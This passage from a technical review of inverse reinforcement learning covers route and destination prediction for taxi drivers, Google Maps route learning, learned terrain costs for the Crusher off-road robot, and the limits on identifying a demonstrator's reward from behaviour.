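A harder test used 1,881 trips that could end anywhere. The model was given between 10% and 90% of each trip, but not how much was left, and had to predict the destination as a single point on the map. The main comparison was with Predestination, a system by Krumm and Horvitz that divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers approach their destination efficiently. Ziebart and colleagues later explained that Predestination measures efficiency by travel time and learns how closely drivers keep to it, while their own model fixes how drivers respond to costs and learns the costs. The table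 gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and true destinations.

| Model | 10% seen | 40% seen | 60% seen | 80% seen | 90% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, 20 by 20 grid | 9.69 | 8.23 | 7.66 | 6.94 | 6.40 |
| Predestination, 40 by 40 grid, average | 7.74 | 5.77 | 4.83 | 4.12 | 3.79 |
| Predestination, 80 by 80 grid, average | 8.69 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
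| Maximum entropy, average | 6.70 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |
| Maximum entropy, most probable point | 11.18 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |

The maximum-entropy model did best early in the trip and near the end, and Predestination was slightly ahead in between. Ziebart and colleagues gave Predestination a simpler prior than its designers had used, so the original system might have done better. Early in a trip, the average of all possible destinations was a much closer guess than the single most probable one. But an average can fall in a river or a field between two likely destinations, so a guess can be close to the true destination without identifying it.

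Even given the first 90% of a trip, the model predicted destinations that were off by more than 3 kilometres on average. Taxi drivers' destinations are hard to predict because their passengers choose them. Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers' destinations to be much easier to predict, since most people visit fewer places, but their routes to be somewhat harder.

### How people infer a goal from movement

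People also infer where someone is going when they watch that person walk across a room. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether the same mathematics predicts these judgements. Members of the MIT subject pool watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of up to three marked goals. The models assumed that the dot followed action-level Boltzmann choice, with a small penalty for every step, and used Bayes' rule to infer its goal.

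In the first experiment, 16 people judged the goal while the dot was on its way. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people saw the dot reach a goal one or more times and predicted its path from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

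| Model | Goal during movement | Earlier goal, judged afterwards | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Looking only at the latest move worked nearly as well as planning in the first experiment, because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. But in some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people thought B less likely, even when its latest moves pointed equally towards A and B. They were taking into account a route the dot could have used but didn't, just as the sums over routes for taxis include routes the driver didn't take.

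No single model performed best in all three experiments. The fixed-goal model could treat the dot's detours only as mistakes, and it fitted people's answers best with a rationality parameter of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model with changing goals. In the third experiment, people inferred a stop on the way if the dot kept passing through the same out-of-the-way place from different starting points. The taxi model has one fixed destination per trip, so if a driver turns off to collect a second passenger, the model has to treat the detour as noise or as evidence for the wrong destination.

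Baker and colleagues measured how closely the models' judgments matched people's. The dot had no goal of its own, so the experiments can't show that either the people or the models were right. In the taxi study, researchers could check the model's guesses against real destinations.

### What 25 drivers' shared weights mean

Both taxi papers pooled the trips of all 25 drivers and learned a single list of weights. If 30% of the trips across the river were by drivers who always take the bridge, and the other 70% were by drivers who never do, pooling them would give the bridge a weight of −0.85, the same as for one driver who takes it on three trips in ten. That weight would correctly predict the group's total but be wrong about every driver, because it suggests a moderate dislike of the bridge that none of them has.

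Ziebart and colleagues point out that the same method can model a single driver if it is trained on that driver's trips instead of the group's. But one driver may provide too little data for the model to generalize well. Pooling many drivers' trips is reasonable for recommending a route that an experienced taxi driver might take, but much less so for learning what a particular driver wants.

The researchers converted costs to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, so a mile of interstate has a cost of about 55 seconds. If a turn has a cost of 20 seconds, drivers as a group treat it like about a third of a mile of interstate. That cost could combine real delay, stress, habit and passengers' requests, so it doesn't show that drivers are trying to save 20 seconds. Because the test trips came from the same 25 drivers as the training trips, the results don't show whether other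 drivers make the same trade-offs.

### Learning routes for the whole world

Google later applied these methods to Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes learning from 110 million routes in an MDP with 200 million states. The researchers divided the world into regions, trained a separate model for each and merged roads where a driver has no choice. The finished model has 360 million parameters. Its rewards can be computed in advance for every road, so an ordinary search algorithm can find the best route for each request.

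Worldwide, the fastest route matched the driver's route exactly on 38.9% of trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the learned rewards raised it to 49.6%. An exact match is a stricter test than the 90% match in Pittsburgh, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

The Google researchers also compared the older methods in nine cities. These are the shares of driving routes that the methods matched exactly, first with a weighted sum of road features and then with a separate adjustable reward for every link in the road network.

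| Method | Weighted features | Reward for every link |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning (later version) | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| Bayesian IRL (most probable reward) | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 49.2% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 49.3% |

With weighted features, maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL performed almost equally well. A more detailed reward improved every method far more than switching between these two did, which fits the Pittsburgh finding that learning the cost function mattered more than the exact noise model.

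The Google researchers' receding-horizon method combines the others by adding up all routes for a set number of steps and assuming the best route after that. With a horizon of ten steps, it was slightly more accurate than maximum entropy and trained 70% faster. The researchers suggest that people may also consider many options nearby and only roughly plan the rest, but the gain in accuracy is too small to be much evidence for this.

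Some of the learned rewards aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. This improved the directions by correcting an error in the map, but it doesn't mean that drivers liked gates. The paper warns that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

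Another problem is that Google collected the routes from people who were using its navigation at the time, so a model trained on their trips may partly learn the app's recommendations. According to Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning*, over 95% of people who use online navigation follow the top recommendation. Zhao and colleagues, who work on Amap, a large Chinese map service, avoid this problem by having a designer state the preference directly instead of inferring it from chosen routes. The designer might ask for the least congestion on a route with at most 1.2 times the minimum time and distance. They use recorded trips only to estimate facts such as travel time.

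Newer work still mostly predicts routes. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that most learned route models don't try to recover the costs a driver perceives on each road. Tran and colleagues reviewed the field in August 2026 and found good evidence that IRL can plan over large networks, but little on whether the learned rewards carry over to another network or predict how drivers respond to a real change, such as a new toll. Trips recorded before the toll can't show whether the rewards predict that response. The reviewers point out that a driver who avoids a tolled road may be sensitive to the price, but may also have to drop a child at school, lack information about the road or be avoiding traffic.

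## What did learned costs do for robots finding their way?

The taxi models used a road map that listed the type, speed and lanes of every segment. A robot crossing open country has to build its own map from camera images and laser readings, and it has no table of costs for driving over things such as bushes. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University learned such costs from demonstrations and used them to drive an off-road vehicle called Crusher for hundreds of kilometres.

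### The step that engineers tuned by hand

The software of an outdoor robot usually has two main parts, perception and planning. Perception turns sensor readings into features of each patch of ground, such as its slope, its colour and the height of anything standing on it. A cost function then turns those features into a single number for each patch, and planning searches for the route with the lowest total cost. Early robots only divided ground into passable and impassable, but most rough terrain is somewhere in between. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) give the example of deciding how far the robot Crusher should travel through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch.

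Engineers usually tuned the cost function by hand, which took a long time with dozens of features per patch. Only someone who understood both perception and planning could do it, and they had to start again whenever a feature changed. When the vehicle made a bad decision, it was hard to tell whether perception, planning or the cost function had caused it. A physical simulation can estimate how likely a patch is to stop the vehicle, but it doesn't determine how much risk is worth taking to save time. Silver and colleagues concluded that people drive well off road but are bad at stating their preferences, much as Abbeel and Ng had found for highway driving.

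### One terrain, two lessons

In 2006 Ratliff and colleagues applied maximum margin planning, which makes the teacher's route score better than every alternative by a margin, to this problem. They tested it only on maps, without driving a robot. For the first experiment, they sorted the pixels of a satellite photograph into five colour classes and added blurred copies, so that the features of a patch also reflected its surroundings. They then gave the program a single example route, which followed a road in one version and kept to the trees in the other, as if the traveller wanted to hide. When it planned a route in a different part of the map, the program followed the road after the first lesson and stayed among the trees after the second.

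The features and the algorithm were the same both times, so the difference came from the demonstrations. The evidence is only a few pictures of routes, but it shows why a single hand-tuned cost function would not suit every purpose. A simulation of what the vehicle can physically cross would have given the same result in both cases.

The second experiment used laser readings taken from a helicopter over a built-up area. The features included the average and spread of height, reflectance and colour in each patch. On parts of the map held back from training, the program found efficient routes that kept to the roads and avoided buildings and grass, even where its routes differed from the teacher's.

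Ratliff and colleagues compared these routes with two alternatives. The first was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move from nearby features and the goal's distance and direction. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly. Even at 85%, the chance of getting 20 moves in a row right is about 4% if the errors are independent.

In the other alternative, a trainer labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a program learned costs from the labels. The trainer had already seen the costs found by margin planning, which should have been a large advantage. The resulting cost map looked right, but the planned routes were much worse. A planner depends on the ratios between costs, which are hard to judge by looking at a map.

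### Costs that are not weighted sums

All of these costs were weighted sums of features, which limited what they could represent. In a later test, reported in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues gave margin planning only a greyscale overhead image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. If roads are mid-grey, between dark trees and pale fields, no weight on brightness can give them the lowest cost. Margin planning learned nearly the same high cost everywhere, so its routes were close to straight lines.

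Their new method, MMPBoost, adds features when the existing ones are not enough:

1. Fit the weights by margin planning with the current features.
2. Plan a route on the resulting map, with the usual bonus for departing from the teacher's route.
3. Label the patches on the planned route +1 and those on the teacher's route −1.
4. Train a small decision tree to predict these labels from the original features.
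5. Add the tree's output to every map as a new feature, and repeat.

The first new feature mostly detected roads, although nobody had labelled any. Adding it made the planned routes on a held-out image follow the teacher's far more closely. MMPBoost also did better than margin planning with extra features hand-designed for this imagery.

The researchers also tried MMPBoost on sensor logs from several kilometres of driving by remote control. They cut the logs into 301 examples, each covering the 10 metres around the robot, and started from features engineers had already designed. After a few rounds, the planned paths were closer to the operator's than those from the robot's existing cost function, which had taken weeks of field testing to tune. However, the comparison was offline and seems to have used the same 301 examples for training and scoring.

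In another use of MMPBoost, Ratliff and colleagues took their examples from a program, a slow planner that finds good routes for a legged robot by choosing every footstep. They used these routes to train a much simpler planner, which treats the robot as a point moving over a map. The slow planner then used the simple planner's cost estimates to set the order of its search. For a simulated two-legged robot, with the settings used in practice, it examined about 11 times fewer possibilities on average than it did with hand-tuned estimates. For LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, the factor was 3.5. This was a useful reduction in computation, but it did not test whether the method could infer what someone wants, because the slow planner's costs were already known.

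Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, introduced a simpler method, LEARCH, which learns the logarithm of the cost. It labels patches in the same way as MMPBoost, fits a simple function h to the labels and makes the update

log C(x) becomes log C(x) + α h(φ(x))

where C(x) is the cost of patch x and α is the step size. This raises costs where the planner goes and the teacher doesn't, and lowers them where only the teacher goes. Because C is the exponential of a sum, it is always positive, as the A* planner requires. If every h is linear, the cost has the form exp(−w · φ). The minus sign means that a positive weight still marks something the teacher likes.

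The exponential also gives costs a wider range. Suppose clear ground has a cost of 1, and a steep slope or dense vegetation alone raises it to 10. A patch with both has a cost of 19 in a weighted sum and 100 under LEARCH. LEARCH can represent terrain that the robot should avoid almost however long the detour, while still distinguishing between easier kinds of ground. It predicted held-out routes clearly better than the weighted sum.

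For Crusher, the researchers mostly used linear functions and added an occasional decision tree as a new feature when progress stopped. A purely nonlinear version fitted the training routes better but did worse on new ones. The mixed version resembled what engineers had been writing by hand, roughly a weighted sum with a few special cases.

### Teachers who take the long way round

People rarely demonstrate the best route exactly. Suppose a teacher crosses a field of uniform grass in a wide curve that covers 12 patches, while the straight route covers 10. The straight route has the lower total cost whenever the cost of grass is positive. The learner gets 12 labels to lower the cost of grass and 10 to raise it, so it keeps lowering the cost and never reproduces the curve. The low cost also undermines what the learner picked up from other routes in which the teacher avoided grass on purpose.

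Silver and colleagues fixed this by giving the two groups of labels equal total weight. The 12 labels and the 10 then cancel out, so the learner doesn't change the cost. This balancing made little difference when the routes came from a planner with known costs, but it made the learned costs significantly better on new examples when people drew the routes. This suggests that human detours were common enough to affect the learned costs.

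Smaller errors need a different remedy. If a teacher draws a route slightly too close to some trees, the learner assigns trees too low a cost. The researchers therefore treated each demonstration as a corridor and used the lowest-cost route inside it as the example. In one case this tripled the learned cost of trees. A narrow corridor improved predictions, but a wide one smoothed away choices the teacher had made deliberately.

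Both remedies assume that the detour was a mistake. Like the river driver's bridge trips, it might instead be a response to something the learner can't see, such as soft ground.

### Crusher and the overhead map

Crusher had six wheels and could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. It planned with two cost maps, a fixed one made in advance from satellite or aerial data and a local one that its cameras and lasers kept updating. The researchers learned costs for the fixed map first. A person drew example routes on an overhead image, and LEARCH found costs that led Crusher's long-range planner to choose similar routes.

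Ratliff and colleagues compared the learned map with one that engineers had already made, over an area of about 60 square kilometres. They tested both maps against routes drawn by a team member who had not worked closely on either map's costs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average mismatch with those routes was 0.551 for the learned map and 0.675 for the engineered one.

A smaller comparison, on 2 square kilometres, shows where the improvement came from. The engineers spent 40 minutes training a classifier to sort the terrain into five types, then 20 minutes choosing a cost for each type. Drawing example routes took 12 minutes.

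| Method | Mismatch with new routes |
|---|---|
| Five terrain types, costs chosen by hand | 0.56 |
| Five terrain types, costs learned | 0.52 |
| All features, costs learned | 0.43 |

Learning better costs for the same five types accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The rest came from using the full set of features, which would have been too many for a person to tune.

The maps also worked on the vehicle. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, reported over 150 kilometres of autonomous driving with them. The total later passed 600 kilometres in trials monitored by the project's sponsor, on courses of up to 20 kilometres across the United States. These distances show that the method was reliable enough to use, but not that it was better than tuning by hand. Two comparisons tested whether it was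 better. In each, Crusher drove the same course with different overhead maps.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First course, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second course, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second course, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
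| Second course, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but faster, and the total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. The difference in average cost was statistically significant at the 5% level, treating each stretch between waypoints as a separate trial. A cost function that engineers had tuned by hand computed the costs in the table from Crusher's onboard sensor data. These costs are a reasonable measure of risk, because the function had a good record in field tests and used much more detailed data than the overhead maps. However, they show how well one cost function agrees with another, not how often the vehicle got into trouble.

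### Learning from what the vehicle could see

The onboard cost function was harder to replace. Engineers had improved it for more than three years and had recorded 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues set out to replace it with one learned from about 3 kilometres of driving by remote control, which took a few hours of human time.

A moving vehicle's map changes constantly because its sensors detect more as it approaches an object. The learner therefore treated each moment of a drive as a separate example, using only the sensor data collected by then. Ideally, each example would have included the route the operator intended at that moment, but nobody had recorded this, so the researchers used the route the operator went on to drive.

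The two routes can differ. An operator may drive straight ahead, see that the way is blocked and turn aside. The turn looks pointless on the earlier map. To remove such moments, Silver and colleagues fitted a very flexible cost function to each drive alone and discarded the moments that it still couldn't explain. In one test, discarding about 10% of a drive slightly improved predictions on other drives. The rule would also discard a moment when the operator reacted to a real hazard that the sensors missed. The researchers suggested that an engineer examine the discarded moments for signs of something missing from the system.

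The learned costs also depended on the planner. Crusher's long-range planner did not account for the vehicle's limited ability to turn, while a short-range planner chose movements the vehicle could make. The researchers learned one cost function with each planner. They learned a third with the short-range planner after replacing each demonstrated path with the most similar movement this planner could choose. Crusher then drove 295 stretches between waypoints with each function, over 150 kilometres in all.

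| Cost function | Average speed (m/s) | Turning rate (degrees/s) | Reversals per metre | Safety stops per stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 3.24 | 6.56 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Learned, long-range planner | 3.34 | 4.96 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Learned, short-range planner | 3.28 | 5.93 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Learned, short-range planner, adjusted examples | 3.39 | 5.08 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

The costs learned with the long-range planner made Crusher too aggressive, and the rate of safety stops doubled. A planner that can turn instantly needs only a small cost to steer it around a rock. The real vehicle has to begin a wide turn early, so the rock needs a higher cost to justify that turn. The operator's view of rocks was the same in both cases, but the learned cost depends on which planner has to imitate the operator, so it doesn't measure how much the operator dislikes rocks.

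The adjusted version drove faster than the engineered one, turned and reversed less, and put less strain on the motors. Its rate of safety stops was not significantly different, but there were only about 9 stops against 8, too few to rule out a moderate difference in safety. The saving in labour is more certain, although the designers still had to choose the features, the form of the cost function, the measure of mismatch and the planner.

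### Parking lots, crowds and unstable machines

Crusher's learned costs covered where to drive but not which movements to prefer, such as gentle turns over sharp ones. Abbeel, Dolgov, Ng and Thrun had studied that problem in *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* (2008). They adapted the method of matching feature totals for a robotic car's planner. The planner's cost function, which they called a potential function, had terms for driving forwards and in reverse, switching between the two, keeping to the lane, leaving the road and curving the path. A driver demonstrated a careful style, a sloppy style and one that used reverse freely. The program learned weights for each style and then planned routes in a parking lot not used in training. A few drives were enough, partly because the designers had already chosen the terms and only a handful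 of trade-offs had to be learned.

A robot indoors also has to stay out of people's way. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, learned a maximum-entropy model of how people walk through a space. Its costs depend on features of the surroundings rather than particular places, so the model can predict new paths after someone moves the furniture, or in a different building. The robot used these predictions to plan routes that balanced its own travel time against disruption to pedestrians, and the researchers measured an improvement over planning without the model. The learned costs describe the pedestrians' preferences but don't determine how many seconds of the robot's time one pedestrian's detour is worth, so that trade-off has to be set separately.

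In *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (2010), Henry, Vollmer, Ferris and Fox used example paths to teach a robot to move as a person would. They extended maximum-entropy IRL to a robot that can see only part of the crowd and has to estimate the rest. Their planner learned to join the flow of people when a space was crowded and to take the shortest path when it was empty. They tested it in a simulator whose pedestrians followed hand-written rules, so real pedestrians might react differently to a robot.

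Work on legged robots and helicopters varied in how much of a reward it learned. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell steered LittleDog across rocky ground by remote control and learned a full cost for each possible next foothold from the shape of the ground, the robot's stretch and its stability. The program compared 961 positions for each step and, like the operator, favoured cracks that held the foot firmly. The published test shows predicted footsteps, not complete walks. Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2008) learned costs for the same kind of robot from advice about both the route of the body and the placing of individual feet. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) flew a real helicopter through flips, rolls and other aerobatics. They combined several imperfect flights by an expert pilot to estimate the manoeuvre the pilot had intended, which gave the controller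 a path to follow. The program mainly learned this path and a model of the helicopter, which could not be used to predict how the pilot would trade speed against safety in a new manoeuvre.

### Building the features as well

MMPBoost can create new features, but it considers only the patches on two routes at a time, the teacher's and the planner's. It also keeps every feature that it starts with, including irrelevant ones. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called FIRL that starts from a long list of simple properties and works out which combinations matter. It alternates between two steps:

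1. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, while staying as close as possible to what the current features can express.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts these rewards from the simple properties. Each branch, such as "fast and near a police car", becomes a feature for the next round.

The first step lets the reward depart from the current features wherever the demonstrations require it, and the second searches for a compact rule that explains the departures. The tree omits any property that never helps predict the reward.

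The researchers tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts. The "lawful" expert drove fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drove fast except near police cars. Both rules combine two properties, so separate weights for speed and position can't express them. Many of the properties on the list were irrelevant. These are the results for the lawful driver:

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance in feature expectations | Average speed |
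|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, starting with one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Standard MMPBoost was no better than margin planning here, because the irrelevant features overwhelmed it. Levine and colleagues then supplied it with only one relevant feature, for speed, and let it add the others. This version matched the expert's average speed exactly, but the average hid the fact that it sometimes drove fast in the right lane, the one thing the expert avoided. FIRL's average speed was slightly too low, but it reproduced the expert's rule.

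FIRL still predicted 23% of actions wrongly, only slightly fewer than the other margin-based methods. Some of these errors may be harmless, since two actions can be equally good. FIRL's larger advantage in feature expectations is better evidence that it found the right combinations. However, the test used only one simulator, chosen by FIRL's designers, and the list included every relevant property, whereas on a real robot someone still has to decide which properties to list.

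## What did the methods assume about the demonstrator, and what happens when an assumption is false?

Under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the apprentice does about as well as the demonstrator, even if the demonstrator is a bad driver. To treat the weights w as the demonstrator's preferences, the learner also needs a model of how preferences turn into behaviour. The models of 2004 to 2010 left out common human failings such as acting from habit or on outdated information.

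### What each method takes for granted

The table compares what the methods require of the demonstrator. Its first column of answers is only about performance, and the last two are about what someone wants.

| The demonstrator... | Feature matching and the game method: guarantee | Margin planning: predicting routes | Bayesian IRL: inferring the reward | Maximum entropy: reading w as preferences |
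|---|---|---|---|---|
| pursues one fixed reward | Not needed | One set of weights must fit every map | Needed | Needed |
| knows how the environment works | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| sees what the learner's features record | Need not see it all, but must not use information the apprentice lacks | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| follows a stationary policy | Not needed | Not needed, because it scores whole routes | Needed | The same probabilities on every trip |
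| plans far ahead | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| errs at random, and less often when errors cost more | Not needed | Allows errors but has no model of them | Needed, for each action | Needed, for each route or choice |
| acts without regard to the learner | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The guarantee in the first column still requires a complete list of features and an apprentice that can reach the demonstrator's totals. Suppose a driver can see a drawbridge from the kitchen window and crosses it only when it is down, which is half of all trips. The bridge is worth 2 when it is down and the tunnel is always worth 1, so the driver averages 1.5 per trip. An apprentice that can't see the bridge before choosing can't average more than 1.

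The reward weights w in Abbeel and Ng's method can be read as the expert's preferences only if the expert is optimal, because the method has no other account of how preferences produce behaviour. Even an optimal expert isn't enough, since many rewards fit the same optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir allowed for mistakes but assumed a fixed reward and a fixed policy. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that taxi drivers efficiently trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other costs on the way to a goal.

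The assumption in the last row of the table is false whenever someone is teaching. A driving instructor may brake early and check the mirrors more often than usual so that the pupil notices. An apprentice that matches feature totals will copy these exaggerations, which may be fine, but a learner that infers rewards will wrongly infer that the instructor prefers to brake early.

### A habit, an outdated belief and a short view

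Suppose a driver takes the bridge on 88% of trips, and the learner records no other difference between the two crossings. Maximum-entropy IRL gives the bridge a weight of about 2, which indicates a strong liking for it. But a driver without that liking could also take the bridge on 88% of trips.

One possibility is that the driver used to work near the bridge and still takes it out of habit on 80% of mornings. On the other mornings, the driver chooses deliberately, with a true weight of −0.5 on the bridge, and takes it 38% of the time. The driver therefore takes the bridge on 88% of all mornings, and the learner infers that the driver likes it, when the driver mildly dislikes it. Watching more mornings only makes the learner more certain. An apprentice that matches this driver loses 0.44 per trip compared with always taking the tunnel. The driver loses the same amount, so the performance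 guarantee holds even though the inferred preference is wrong.

The driver may also have a false belief. Suppose the driver is indifferent between the crossings but thinks the tunnel still has a toll, which feels like a loss of 2. The city abolished the toll last year, and the learner's current map shows no toll, so the learner again infers that the driver likes the bridge. If someone tells the driver that the toll is gone, the driver's share of bridge trips will fall to 50%, but the learner will still predict 88%.

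A demonstrator's short planning horizon can cause more complicated errors. Suppose a driver can take a bridge, which has a view worth 1 but leads into a traffic jam worth −3, or a tunnel route worth 0. The driver considers only the next stretch of road, so only the view affects the choice. With a rationality parameter of 1, the driver takes the bridge 73% of the time. A learner that assumes full planning infers that the view and the jam together are worth +1, when they are worth −2.

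More evidence can then make some of the learner's estimates worse. At another junction, the driver faces a similar jam directly and avoids it 95% of the time, so the learner correctly infers a weight of −3 for the jam. To keep the bridge route's total at +1, the learner then has to raise the value of the view from 1 to 4. If the jam after the bridge clears, the learner will predict that the driver takes the bridge on 98% of trips, but the driver will still take it on 73%.

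Ramachandran and Amir's short-sighted expert planned nearly as far ahead as the task required, so their good results don't show what would happen with a driver who looks only one step ahead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch argue in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the 2008 maximum-entropy path formula tacitly assumes a short-sighted demonstrator. Their argument applies to a demonstrator who discounts later rewards. If rewards aren't discounted and outcomes aren't random, the formula describes a driver who plans to the end of the trip.

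### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even with a correct model of the demonstrator and unlimited data, a learner can't always find the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell described one reason in 1999, now called potential shaping. Choose any number h(s) for each state and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The change adds γh(s′) to the driver's reward on arriving at state s′ and subtracts h(s′) on leaving it one step later. Discounting makes these amounts equal, so they cancel. Over a whole trip, the change adds up to −h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, provided that h is zero at the destination. This total is the same for every route, so it can't affect the driver's choice.

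For example, suppose the bridge and the tunnel come out in different places, each with a single road to work, and γ = 0.9. These two sets of rewards differ by potential shaping, with h = 90 at home, h = 100 at the tunnel exit and h = 0 elsewhere:

| Stretch of road | Small rewards | Large rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Home to the far bank by bridge | 0.5 | −89.5 |
| Bridge exit to work | 0 | 0 |
| Home to the far bank by tunnel | 0 | 0 |
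| Tunnel exit to work | 0 | −100 |

With the small rewards, the bridge route is worth 0.5 and the tunnel route 0. With the large rewards, the bridge is worth −89.5 and the tunnel −90. The bridge is better by 0.5 in both cases, so a driver who follows the Boltzmann rule takes it on 62% of trips.

Cao and colleagues worked out every reward that fits a given policy when the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model. The soft Bellman equations can be rearranged to give

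R(s, a) = ln P(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The demonstrations reveal P(a | s) but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that any choice of V gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour, and that no other rewards do. An MDP with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

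Rewards that depend on chance outcomes are also ambiguous, because only their average affects a choice made before the outcome is known. If a drawbridge is down half the time, rewards of 2 when it is down and 0 when it is up lead to the same choices as rewards of 100 and −98, since both pairs average 1.

### What a second environment adds

Rewards that predict the same behavior in one setting can predict different behavior in another. Suppose a second driver has the same rewards as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. With the small rewards, this driver also takes the bridge on 62% of trips. With the large ones, the jam after the tunnel comes later and is discounted to only −50, so the driver almost never takes the bridge.

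Cao and colleagues proved that observing two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities is often enough to identify the reward up to an added constant. Subtracting one policy's equations from the other's removes the reward and leaves linear equations for the two sets of values. The reward can be identified when the environments differ enough for these equations to have a single solution, apart from added constants. Observing more demonstrators does not determine the reward's constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same problem for two and three demonstrators, including two who share an environment and differ only in their discount factors.

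A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. On the last step, the demonstrator's choice depends only on that step's reward and any known final reward. With more steps left, the same choice also depends on what happens later. Kuno Kim and colleagues used this difference in 2021 to identify rewards that don't change over time in deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes and gave exact conditions on which states the demonstrator can reach and how varied the routes are.

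These theorems assume exact knowledge of the policies, and small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the reward. In the river example, the reward after the tunnel is the difference between two drivers' preferences for the bridge, divided by the difference between their discount factors. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the difference in preferences causes an error of 0.25 in the reward. If they are 0.9 and 0.88, the same error causes an error of 5. Cao and colleagues warn that estimates in practice need environments different enough to limit such errors.

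Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), let the learner choose the environments. They separated harmless ambiguities, such as whether all rewards are multiplied by 2, from those that more experiments can remove. Their algorithm identifies a reward on d states to within ε by observing the agent in a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. This is possible in simulated mazes, but impractical for learning a driver's preferences, because it would require rebuilding a city's roads. Amin and Singh also analysed learners with a limited choice of environments and few demonstrations.

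### When the way of choosing is unknown too

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where the learner must infer this too. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

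Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits every policy. Here are four explanations of the regular driver, who always takes the bridge and the main street:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route | Likes the bridge and the main street |
| Takes the bridge and the main street whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the driver takes, 0 for the others |
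| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the driver takes, 0 for the others |

Watching the driver in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the driver does there. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how much a learner can lose by not knowing the reward. Whatever policy the learner adopts, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst loss any policy could have.

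Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying any planner to its reward produces the policy. This takes little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
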